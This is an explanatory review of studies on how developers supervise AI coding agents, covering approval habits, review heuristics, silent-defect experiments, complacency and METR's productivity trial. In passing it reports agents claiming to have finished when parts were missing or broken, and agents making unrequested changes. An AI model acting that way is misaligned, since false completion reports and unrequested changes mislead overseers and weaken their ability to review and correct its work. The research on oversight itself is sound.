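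Developers who knew of problems with agents tended to review their actions less closely. Among respondents aware of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who approve more loosely may see more incidents because they cause more of them, and the group that reported none had only 46 people, so the difference doesn't show that awareness makes developers careless. Developers of safety-critical systems, where failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported looser approval for six of the seven action types. This finding is more worrying and harder to dismiss.

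Survey respondents also rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. For testing, 53% of respondents chose 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning, but some people supervised testing closely and others let agents plan alone. Wu and colleagues conclude that autonomy depends more on the developer than on the activity.

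That is probably right, but 70.3% of the variation falls into neither category. Some of it may come from developers adjusting to the task in their own ways. For example, one may trust an agent with tests but not documentation, while another does the opposite. Some of the difference between developers may also come from how they use rating scales. But developers who gave agents more freedom showed no sign of compensating elsewhere. They approved actions without close review more often and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access.

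These answers are self-reported and cover the past month or the respondent's most recent typical month. Respondents may differ in what they count as close review. Agents also differ in which actions need approval, and the survey did not ask which actions respondents had approved in advance.

### What supervision is for, and what it costs

The survey's answers on intervention are fairly consistent with Anthropic's records. Of the respondents, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only about a third intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command. Developers seem to supervise mainly to keep the agent on the right task, and permission prompts do little to help with that. When Wu and colleagues asked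 when agents should check in, 57% wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code.

Developers who watch an agent and interrupt it can still miss a lot. The researchers propose testing whether these developers look less closely at approval requests. If they do, Anthropic would be partly right that developers have changed how they supervise agents, but the change would carry a risk, because a dangerous command can do its damage before anyone watching has time to react.

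Developers also find supervision tiring. Although 83% of respondents said agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. The most demanding was understanding and reviewing code they had not written. These ratings probably reflect some general tiredness with the job, but they help explain why people would rather let an agent run and deal with the result later.

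Review is still difficult when developers postpone it, since 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Like the GitLab survey's question about bottlenecks, this one asked for agreement with a statement, so the true share may be lower. Over half found large changes or changes across several files difficult to review, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks, or to handle approval requests and other interruptions, were somewhat more likely to report approving such code, though the correlations were weak (0.24 and 0.22).

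Only 20% of respondents kept or audited a log of what their agents had done. Without a log, a developer who looks away for 40 minutes has only the finished files and the agent's summary to judge the work by. That summary may be wrong, since 41% of respondents said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

When asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, 66% of those who answered said more reliable work. But 59% asked for something besides reliability, such as ways to see what the agent is doing, limit what it can touch, or undo its mistakes. One respondent said they would be much more comfortable if it were "difficult for the agent to create a large, silent failure."

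## How do developers decide what to check and how?

Developers can't look closely at everything an agent does, so they have to choose what to check. Surveys and usage records capture some of these choices but few of the reasons, which researchers can learn only by talking to developers or watching them work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All 17 used agents for professional work at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

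Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked for the same technology company as the researchers. The researchers had wanted a broader mix, but confidentiality agreements made developers at other firms reluctant to talk. The interviewer asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's run. The researchers identified four kinds of oversight from the answers: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it, and reviewing the result. They acknowledge that the order of the questions shaped these categories.

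### Making the work easier to check

Some participants set limits by changing the agent's permissions or writing standing instructions about the codebase. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another called his instruction file "the most important asset" and revised it constantly. Others kept the default settings, and several felt they had little control over what the agent did.

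Developers put more effort into planning, partly to save themselves review later. They drafted plans with the agent, questioned its choices, and broke tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. A small piece touches fewer files and leaves the agent fewer decisions to make alone. One participant learned the risk of leaving decisions to an agent when it made an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it hours later, and decided differently in another part.

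It is hard to know how much to spell out for the agent. "If you provide a high level plan, you get high level code," one developer said. The music school's developer would have had to guess in advance that the agent needed to be told how refunds are stored.

The interviewed developers rarely monitored agents while the agents were working, whereas more than half of the respondents in Wu and colleagues' survey said they did. The length of the tasks may explain the difference. On production code, the interviewed developers usually gave agents tasks that took a "few dozen seconds to a minute", which left little to monitor. They noticed problems through signs such as an unusually long run. One found that an agent he tried to redirect "doesn't get back on track", so he would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Wu and colleagues ran their survey a year later, when agents could work for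 longer, so the interviews may understate how much developers monitor agents now.

### Reading code that somebody else wrote

Participants talked most about reviewing the finished work, and they described two obstacles. The first was that they were unfamiliar with code they had not written. One participant who wanted to change a font size spent "quite a bit of time" working out how the agent had built the page. Another compared code to handwriting, because people read their own much faster than anyone else's.

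A developer reading an agent's code has to work out what the agent decided, and may not notice that there was a decision to make. A developer who wrote a billing program themselves, for example, would have had to decide how to store a refund, and would probably remember that decision when reading the code later. Wu and colleagues' respondents found working out the agent's decisions the most demanding part of supervision.

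Developers can also gradually lose their understanding of the code as agents make many changes. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper about adjusting how independently agents work, surveyed 21 experienced users. Of these, 12 worried about losing their understanding of the codebase, and 13 worried about subtle bugs getting through review. Subtle bugs are harder to notice in a codebase that the reviewer no longer understands.

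Developers can use an overview of a change to help them review it. One participant in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study asks an agent to draw how data flows through a large pull request, so he can see whether the main parts connect properly. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, 2026) presents a design, developed with JetBrains, that takes the reviewer from an overview of a change to individual files and then to short pieces of code. Of the respondents, 63% expected it to reduce their review effort compared with their current tools, but their expectations are weak evidence that it would.

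### Three rounds to fix one refund

The other obstacle is that an agent asked to fix a mistake may also change other parts of the code, sometimes unnecessarily. Developers then feel that they have to read the whole change again.

Suppose the agent's first version of the refund change is 120 lines long. The music school's developer reads all of it, notices that the total leaves out refunds, and asks the agent to subtract them. In the 140-line second version, the total is correctly zero for a student who paid $40 and got $40 back. But the agent has also rewritten the function that selects each month's entries to use the lesson date instead of the entry date. If the school refunds an April lesson in May, the refund changes April's total, which the school has already sent out, and never appears on May's statement.

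The developer did not mention dates, so rerunning the sample account would show only that the agent fixed the original problem. They find the new mistake because they read all 140 lines. They ask the agent to restore the old rule, and it returns a third version with 150 lines, which they have to read to find out that it is correct.

They have now read 410 lines to accept a change of 150. If they saved each version, they could read only the diff between one version and the next. If the agent altered 30 lines in the second round and 20 in the third, they would read 170 lines in total. This is useful but not completely safe, because a new line can change what an old one does. In the second version, for example, the line that adds up the entries is unchanged, but it adds up different entries.

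Feedback can lead an agent to change more than the task requires. *Adversarial Review* (2026), which tests a system where AI reviewers question a coding agent, describes a task that required adding one option to a program for writing tables. An agent without reviewers solved it in 24 lines. When the agent had reviewers, one asked during planning what would happen if the user called a related function separately. The agent then added that function and removed an existing setting, neither of which the task required, and its 32-line version failed the tests. This is a single case with feedback from an AI, but Wu and colleagues' respondents also often gave unrequested changes as a reason for stepping in.

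How much re-reading this causes depends on how many rounds a typical change needs, which the interviews did not measure. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a finding that users pushed back in 44% of turns. This suggests that corrections are routine, although the figure is second-hand and users who push back may not be asking for a new version of the code.

### Four rules of thumb

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers used four rules of thumb to keep review manageable. Each can work well on some changes, but the refund mistake could get past all of them.

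| Rule of thumb | What the developer does | How the refund mistake gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The plan shows what the agent did | Checks the plan and reads little of the code | The plan and the code agree, and both leave refunds out |
| Passing tests mean the code is correct | Reads the test results | No existing test covers refunds |
| A quick look will reveal any problem | Skims the files, function names or the agent's summary | The faulty line looks deliberate |
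| The agent can be trusted on unfamiliar matters | Accepts what they can't judge | A newcomer doesn't know how the program stores refunds |

The researchers at first disagreed about whether these checking methods were risky shortcuts or ways of coping. They eventually agreed that the methods were imperfect but necessary, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. That seems fair for changes where mistakes are unlikely or easy to fix.

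Relying on the plan is the most surprising of the four, since participants also complained that agents stray from their instructions. The developer whose agent had forgotten its own decisions responded by writing more detailed specifications for agents to "blindly follow". *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a case of much heavier reliance on a specification, in a change to 189 files in a codebase of 717,000 lines. The person in charge skimmed the specification and applied the agent's code without inspecting it. The agent checked the specification against the existing code 14 times, then checked its new code against the specification 17 times, and the process could stop once two passes in a row had found nothing. Repeated passes can find places where the code departs from the specification, but if the specification misstates what people wanted, as the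 refund plan did, the agent may keep confirming that the code matches it.

The rule about unfamiliar matters can apply even to a developer who reads all the code. One participant released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said, but he admitted that he was not qualified to judge Go code. He could truthfully report in a survey that he had read all the code, but that answer would not show how well he could judge it.

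### Do experienced developers control their agents?

These rules seem to conflict with *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025). The paper concludes that experienced developers control agents through planning, prompting and validation, and avoid vibe coding, which means trusting an agent's code instead of reviewing it carefully.

Between August and October 2025, the researchers watched 13 developers work for 45 minutes each and then interviewed them. They also emailed a survey to 4,141 people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and 99 developers responded. All participants had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers deliberately surveyed people likely to be enthusiastic about AI, which makes the respondents' caution more striking.

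The observed developers kept each request small, with a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. Two had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, all working on unfamiliar tasks, didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and tried out the resulting program. The last wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the existing system.

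When the nine careful reviewers wanted something changed, five asked the agent to do it and four edited the code themselves. One of the four said this would "save time in the long run" because he wouldn't have to explain everything again. Editing by hand should also avoid much of the re-reading, since the developer already knows which lines changed.

The disagreement between the two studies is partly about what "control" means. Huang and colleagues count refusing to let an agent install a package as control, as well as using a debugger (a tool for examining a program as it runs) to track down a fault. Neither requires reading all the code, so a developer can control an agent in their sense while relying on the rules of thumb that Dhanorkar and colleagues describe.

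How closely developers check an agent's work also depends partly on the stakes. One participant in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study was happy with "letting the agent just run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration, while others reviewed additions to existing products line by line. Several people interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of security awareness, also said that they reviewed code going into production more rigorously than internal or experimental code. In Huang and colleagues' survey, all 12 respondents who mentioned prototypes or small projects considered agents suitable for them, and all eight who mentioned high-stakes or privacy-sensitive work considered agents unsuitable for it.

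But the observed sessions suggest that familiarity matters at least as much. All five developers who worked on production software reviewed every change. Of the seven others who had an agent's code to read, the four working within their expertise reviewed every change, and the three working outside it did not. (Elsewhere, the paper lists the task of one of these four as outside their field.) All five production tasks were also familiar, so the sessions can't show what these developers would do with unfamiliar production code, such as the feature that one developer released in Go.

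It makes some sense for developers to read less of the code they don't understand well, because they are less likely to find mistakes in it. Unfortunately, this means they may read the least of the code they are least able to judge.

The two studies are therefore mostly compatible, although Huang and colleagues claim more in their title than their evidence supports. Their participants chose their own tasks and talked through their work while two researchers watched, which probably made them more careful than usual.

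### When is a working screen enough?

For a prototype, or a page that just needs to look right, many developers accept the code if the program visibly works. The three observed developers who didn't necessarily read the code all tested it through the program's interface. That is a reasonable way to find a misplaced button, but it would likely miss a mistake in the billing program, because the wrong total would look believable on the screen.

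Developers are more willing to rely on passing tests when they trust the tests. One participant in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study argued that developers could treat the code as "a complete black box" if people took full responsibility for the test cases and the cases captured everything the product's designers wanted. These conditions are hard to meet. Some developers read the code closely only where a test has failed.

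Developers tend to read every line when a change has to fit into a larger system and other people will depend on their knowledge of it. Even tests that catch every mistake can't give them that knowledge. "I read every single line. I approve every single line," said one participant. He explained that colleagues in meetings make decisions based on his knowledge of exactly how the code works.

Experienced developers disagree about whether they need to read an agent's code, even when they hold themselves responsible for the result. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) examines the 2025 writings of four well-known programmers who had adopted agents early, all of whom accepted that responsibility. Mitchell Hashimoto sometimes let an agent attempt a difficult bug, but he removed any fix he couldn't understand. "I'm not shipping code I don't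 understand," he wrote. Peter Steinberger, who ran between three and eight agents at once, admitted that "most code I don't read" and said that knowing the system's parts and overall design was usually enough.

### How common are these habits?

Interviews can't show how common these habits are among developers. Dhanorkar and colleagues set out to find what kinds of oversight exist, so a habit that five of their 17 participants mentioned could be rare or nearly universal. Huang and colleagues found nine out of 13, but even if the 13 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 91%. Both studies also took place in 2025, before more reliable models made it easier to hand over larger tasks.

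Larger surveys add a little evidence. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 56% said they inspected diffs and 38% said they relied on automated tests, but the survey did not establish which changes they checked in which way. Ververs and colleagues followed their study of the four programmers with a survey in August and September 2026, which included 171 people who used agents at least monthly. Respondents said who *should* do each task, so the survey measured opinions instead of habits. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and their own contacts, and most respondents worked in Germany.

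Of the agent users who answered, 86% said the final judgment on whether a change is ready to ship should rest mainly or entirely with a person, and 73% said the same about defining what counts as evidence that it works. They were more divided about who should review a change for gaps, risks and problems, with 36% favoring the human, 36% favoring the agent, and 28% wanting them to share the work about equally. So at least half of these users want a person to make the final decision and an agent to do about half or more of the reviewing.

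## Do developers who check find the mistakes?

Most developers check an agent's code in some way. To measure how often such checks find mistakes, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment, published in October 2026, in which 36 people each wrote six short Python functions with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, the code was wrong, the automatic checks failed, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect and the automatic checks passed.

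Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The total excludes one defect because a participant did no work on their last task. Functions had to pass checks before participants could hand them over, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

### Checking the billing function

The music school's refund mistake comes from one of these tasks, in which the agent's function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

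The required checks passed, so a participant who wanted more evidence had to look for it. One who tested a cancelled charge would get the right total and might feel they had covered the tricky part.

Testing a charge with an equal refund exposes the defect, but a participant who ran that test still had to notice that the total was wrong, correct the code and run the test again. Participants could also find the faulty line by reading the code.

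Nine of the 12 people who received this version fixed it, which made it the easiest of the six silent defects.

| Task | What the agent's code did wrong | A test that reveals it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignored refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags during the final sort | The same tag in both spellings | 6 of 12 |
| Waitlist | Kept a member's first-listed request instead of the earliest | An earlier request that appears later in the list | 5 of 11 |
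| Equipment | Kept a machine's first-listed status instead of the latest | Two readings listed out of time order | 4 of 12 |
| Attendance | Listed each member once overall instead of once per class | A member who attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Conflicts | Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | One class that starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |

In the defect that was hardest to find, the agent had written `<=` where the function needed `<`, so the function combined a class ending at ten and another starting at ten in the same room into one booking. It still gives the right answer for classes that really overlap, and the line looks normal to anyone who isn't thinking about back-to-back classes.

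The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed 57% of the three easiest defects and 22% of the three hardest, a difference the researchers did not expect when they piloted the tasks.

### Where the checking went wrong

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more to evaluate the code than the required check. The researchers examined the messages, test runs and edits to find out why so many defects still got through.

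For six of the 43 defects that participants failed to fix, they did no extra checking. For another 23, they did generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. In five cases, the participant tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In five more, a test exposed the defect but the participant misread the result. In the last four, the participant recognized the defect but failed to fix it.

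About four in five misses therefore happened before the participant had any evidence of the defect. When participants did produce such evidence, they fixed 26 of 35 defects. The hard part was deciding what to test. One participant noticed that the supplied example did not cover tags in mixed upper and lower case, and reported, "When I tested that requirement myself, it failed." Another had "mostly copied the instructions" and asked the agent to handle edge cases, which left the agent to decide what those were.

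This breakdown is based on recorded actions, so it may count someone who read the code carefully but left no record of it as having made only a generic check.

Close reading has its own weaknesses. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, judged AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a function's result meets a condition and raises an error if it doesn't. Participants saw a function, which they could assume was correct, and decided whether the assertion described it accurately.

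Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and accepted the other half of the incorrect ones. Overall, that is better than guessing. In one example, a function returned the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion required a repeat whenever a shared item appeared twice in the first list, and only 10% of the people who saw it realized it was wrong.

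In a follow-up, ten programmers talked through their reasoning on five assertions each. When they judged an assertion wrong, they had usually worked through an input that would break it, mostly to confirm a suspicion. Seven of the 12 answers that involved intuition were wrong, compared with four of the other 38. These numbers are small, but they fit the results for silent defects, where participants also did well once they had a concrete example that the code got wrong.

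### Confidence is a poor guide

Participants who missed silent defects rarely suspected it. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements, and they gave a 4 or 5 to 34 of the 43 tasks they failed (79%). In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when participants had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Asking developers how sure they are would therefore do very little to help a team decide which changes need a second look.

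Kaufman and Murali found much the same. Their participants' average confidence was around 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they had judged it correctly. When a comment beside the assertion left out one of its conditions, participants were less accurate than those whose comment matched it exactly, and more confident than those who saw no comment. An agent's summary of its own work might mislead a reviewer in the same way, although the experiment didn't test summaries of whole changes.

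The problem is older than coding agents. In 2022, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues published *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, an experiment with an assistant built on an early OpenAI coding model. People with the assistant wrote less secure code than people without it, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

Participants in the 2026 experiment gave more useful answers when asked how thoroughly they had checked. Sixteen of them fixed one silent defect but missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher on the task where they fixed the defect. Some of that difference may come from hindsight, since finding a defect gives people good reason to think they checked thoroughly. The ratings were also useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person, because participants who generally gave high ratings did not spend more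 time or run more tests than those who generally gave low ones.

Success was more clearly linked to time spent on the task. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But the 10.8 minutes include time spent fixing the defect, so the gap overstates how much longer successful participants spent looking for it. The difference was much smaller among Kaufman and Murali's participants, who had nothing to fix. They took an average of 123 seconds to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake.

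The successful participants also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%). They may have been reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong. Data from eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch did not reliably distinguish the two groups of tasks.

### What happens after a failure, and after a success

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round of the session and 51% in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them whether their first three solutions had worked. One participant, who had been sure of all three, said that learning one had failed "made me think there might be a trap in the questions."

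The share of tasks in which developers did some extra checking stayed at about 91% in the second round, but they seem to have checked better. They produced evidence of the defect in 57% of tasks, up from 42%, and recognized it in 54%, up from 31%. The improvement may come partly from practice and partly from the feedback. At work, a developer who misses a silent defect might not hear about it for months, if ever.

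A visible failure had no clear overall effect on how often participants fixed silent defects. They fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. But timing may have mattered. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after the visible failure, and one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

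The drop is large, but the 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Their totals also disagree, since the separate counts add up to 13 defects fixed after a visible failure, but 40% of 35 tasks is 14. If the missing defect belongs to the 11 tasks, their rate doubles to 18%.

The pattern would fit what psychologists call automation complacency, a tendency to monitor a system less closely because it has been reliable. One of the 12 people the researchers interviewed before their experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The idea of automation complacency comes from decades of research on automated systems. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described one of the "ironies of automation": automating routine work turns people into supervisors but takes away the practice they need to step in when something fails.

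Looking less closely at a reliable agent is partly sensible, because a check is less useful when mistakes are rare. But one correct task is weak evidence that an agent has become reliable, so a fall from 50% to 9% would be an overreaction.

Complacency could also cancel much of the benefit of a better agent. Suppose an agent leaves silent defects in 10 of every 100 changes, and a developer catches 39% of them. About six get through. If a better agent leaves only five, but the developer relaxes and catches 9%, between four and five get through. Halving the agent's mistakes would then reduce the number that reach users by only about a quarter. The 9% is far too uncertain to use as a forecast, but even a smaller drop in attention would cancel some of the improvement.

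### Would professionals do better at work?

Professional developers have some advantages over the people in this experiment. Of the 36 participants, 23 rated their Python as intermediate and six as beginner. They were checking unfamiliar code for an invented business, and one admitted putting in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes". A developer who had worked on the music school's billing program for a year would probably think of testing a refund much sooner.

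Feeling responsible for the work may also help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question AI researchers to find out whether they understand the work they are responsible for. It cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less bias towards the automation's output.

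In other ways, checking was easier in the experiment than it would be at work. The functions were short, and a task brief set out all the requirements, whereas at work some requirements, such as how refunds should behave, may not be written down. The agent was wrong in two tasks out of three, and half of those failures were obvious, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent is usually right. If people check less carefully after an agent succeeds, they may catch a smaller share of its mistakes when it is usually right.

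Some of these differences would raise the detection rate and others would lower it, so professionals at work could catch far more or far fewer than 39% of silent defects. Kaufman and Murali did test professionals, but on assertions, which are only a line or two long, and the participants didn't have to decide what to look for.

A more realistic experiment would ask professional developers to review agents' pull requests in a codebase they know. Most of the pull requests would be correct, a few would contain silent defects, and the developers would not know how many. The researchers could then measure how often developers caught the defects and how often they rejected good code. They could also vary how often the agent was wrong, to test whether developers relax when mistakes are rare.

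### Does relying on AI weaken the ability to check?

Participants who knew Python better fixed more silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%. There was no detectable difference between participants who often handed multistep tasks to AI and those who rarely did.

The link with Python skill is tentative, because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Kaufman and Murali had a larger sample and found no sign that general programming experience or Python expertise predicted accuracy. The two results may be compatible, since Kaufman and Murali's participants only had to judge a line of code, while those in the smaller study had to devise tests and repair a function.

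If programming skill helps people check an agent's work, it matters how they will acquire that skill once agents write most of the code. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 52 developers who were new to Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions, and the other half worked without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

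The group with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the available points, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. The group was not significantly faster. The score gap was smallest on questions about reading code and largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. That is worrying because checking depends on recognizing errors. The researchers suggest that people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and learned by solving them.

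The quiz tested what people learned about a new library in about half an hour, so it can't show whether experienced developers gradually lose skills they already have.

Quiz scores also seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants left all the coding to it, finished fastest, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked it only conceptual questions and averaged 65%, even though they ran into many errors. These groups are tiny. Participants also chose their own approach, so the second group may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

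Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. In trials by Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 people in total, AI help improved people's immediate performance but worsened their later performance without it. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

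A developer who uses an agent doesn't even have to copy the code into place. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's understanding of their own program. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One group had an agent that edited the files directly. The other had a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

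The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but knew less about what they had built. When asked which of two equivalent pieces of code was in their program, they answered correctly 59% of the time, compared with 96% for the chatbot group. They correctly identified the purpose of a piece of their code 63% of the time, compared with 86% for the chatbot group. But the groups did about equally well, at 74% and 75%, when asked what would happen if part of the code changed.

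The question about changes is probably the closest to what a reviewer does, so that last result is mildly encouraging, although Balepur and colleagues suspect the question may have been too easy. Recognizing one's own code from memory matters less for checking, because a reviewer can open the file. The weaker scores on questions about the code's purpose are harder to dismiss, because the students had the code in front of them.

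Everyone then had 20 minutes to add three features to their program, including a reset button. Both groups used the chatbot rather than an agent. The agent group met 4 percentage points more of the requirements on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 16 points fewer to 24 points more, so there was no clear difference.

Based on a statistical model, two effects appear to have roughly cancelled out. The agent group started with better code, which raised their score by about 18 points, but understood it less well, which lowered it by about 20. The experiment randomly assigned the tools but not how well students understood their code, so these separate estimates are less reliable than the overall comparison.

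Students who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher on the questions, which seems to conflict with the finding that confidence is a poor guide. Part of the pattern may come from combining the two groups, because the agent group both rated its understanding lower and scored lower. It is also easier to notice that a program is unfamiliar than to notice one wrong line in it. Students in the agent group still preferred the agent, even though they recognized that they understood less. One of them rarely reviewed the agent's changes, despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

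These two programming experiments suggest that people learn a program less well by reviewing its code than by writing it. The seven students who at least sometimes accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions. The six who sometimes accepted edits by sending another prompt averaged 62%, though they had also done worse on a quiz before the task. Even the file-by-file students averaged less than the chatbot group. The AI's code had no planted mistakes in either experiment, so the results can't show that people with weaker understanding miss more mistakes.

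## How much time does checking take, and why did experienced developers misjudge their speed?

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who fixed a silent defect spent almost twice as long on the task as people who missed it. Checking uses up some of the time an AI tool is supposed to save, and researchers measured this loss before coding agents were common. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues studied 21 programmers using GitHub Copilot, then a code completion tool. Each programmer spent up to 20 minutes on a coding task, then immediately watched a recording of the session and labelled what they had been doing at each moment.

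On average, the developers spent 22.4% of the session verifying Copilot's suggestions, more than on any other activity. Writing new code came second, at 14%. The activities that Copilot added to the job, including verifying suggestions, waiting for them and editing them, took up 51.5% of the session.

These shares may be higher than in everyday use, because 11 of the 21 programmers had never used Copilot before. They may also not apply to agents, which hand over their work less often.

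The labels also show when programmers checked suggestions. In 61 cases, they accepted a suggestion without properly checking it and planned to return to it later. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had checked before accepting. Software that records only how long a suggestion stays on the screen would miss this later work. Counting it nearly doubled Mozannar and colleagues' estimate of the time programmers spent dealing with Copilot.

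### The 2025 trial

The Copilot study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the programmers would have finished sooner without the tool. METR ran a randomized trial from February to June 2025 to answer that question. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), included 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

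Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on that task. Developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

On tasks where METR allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, chat and code completion, along with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They used Cursor's agent in 55% of these tasks. METR paid developers $150 an hour, so they had no financial reason to hurry, with or without AI. They timed their own active work, including any changes requested in code review.

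The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had reduced their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer; METR, 2026). The table applies these percentages to a task that takes one hour without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | Minutes for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 |
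| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 48 |
| Measured | 19% more | 71 (interval 61 to 83) |

The developers therefore believed they had saved 12 minutes on a task where they had lost 11.

To get the 19%, Becker and colleagues had to allow for the fact that some tasks were harder than others. They fitted the equation

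log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε,

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast for the task without AI, and ε is the variation that the equation leaves unexplained. The effect of AI is e^β − 1, so a 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The adjustment matters because chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. A plain comparison of the two averages gives a slowdown of 34%.

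The slowdown was fairly robust. On tasks with a full screen recording, it was 25% when measured from the recordings and 24% when measured from the developers' own time records. By METR's estimates, three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI. But the study included only 16 developers, and they were working on code they knew unusually well. The paper says that AI might speed up most other developers, and that later models might speed up the developers in the study. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, and METR now thinks that developers probably work faster with AI than they did then.

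### How much of the slowdown was checking?

METR paid people to watch recordings of the developers' screens and label each activity to within about ten seconds. After excluding broken or unreliable recordings, it had 74 tasks, 44 of them with AI allowed. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output, and doing nothing visible on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time on these tasks, and waiting took about 4%.

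The one-hour task took 71 minutes with AI, and reviewing and cleaning made up 9% of that, or a little over six minutes. If they had taken no time and nothing else had changed, the task would still have taken 65 minutes, so checking could account for a bit more than half of the 11-minute slowdown. Removing the waiting as well would bring the task down to about 62 minutes, which is still over an hour, so the AI's help with the remaining work did not quite make up for the time spent on prompts and the extra idle time.

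This calculation is rough, partly because the size of the slowdown is so uncertain. If the true slowdown was 2%, reviewing and cleaning took more time than the slowdown added, while at 39% they took about a third as much time as it added. METR also labelled shorter recordings first, so the 9% may not hold for longer tasks.

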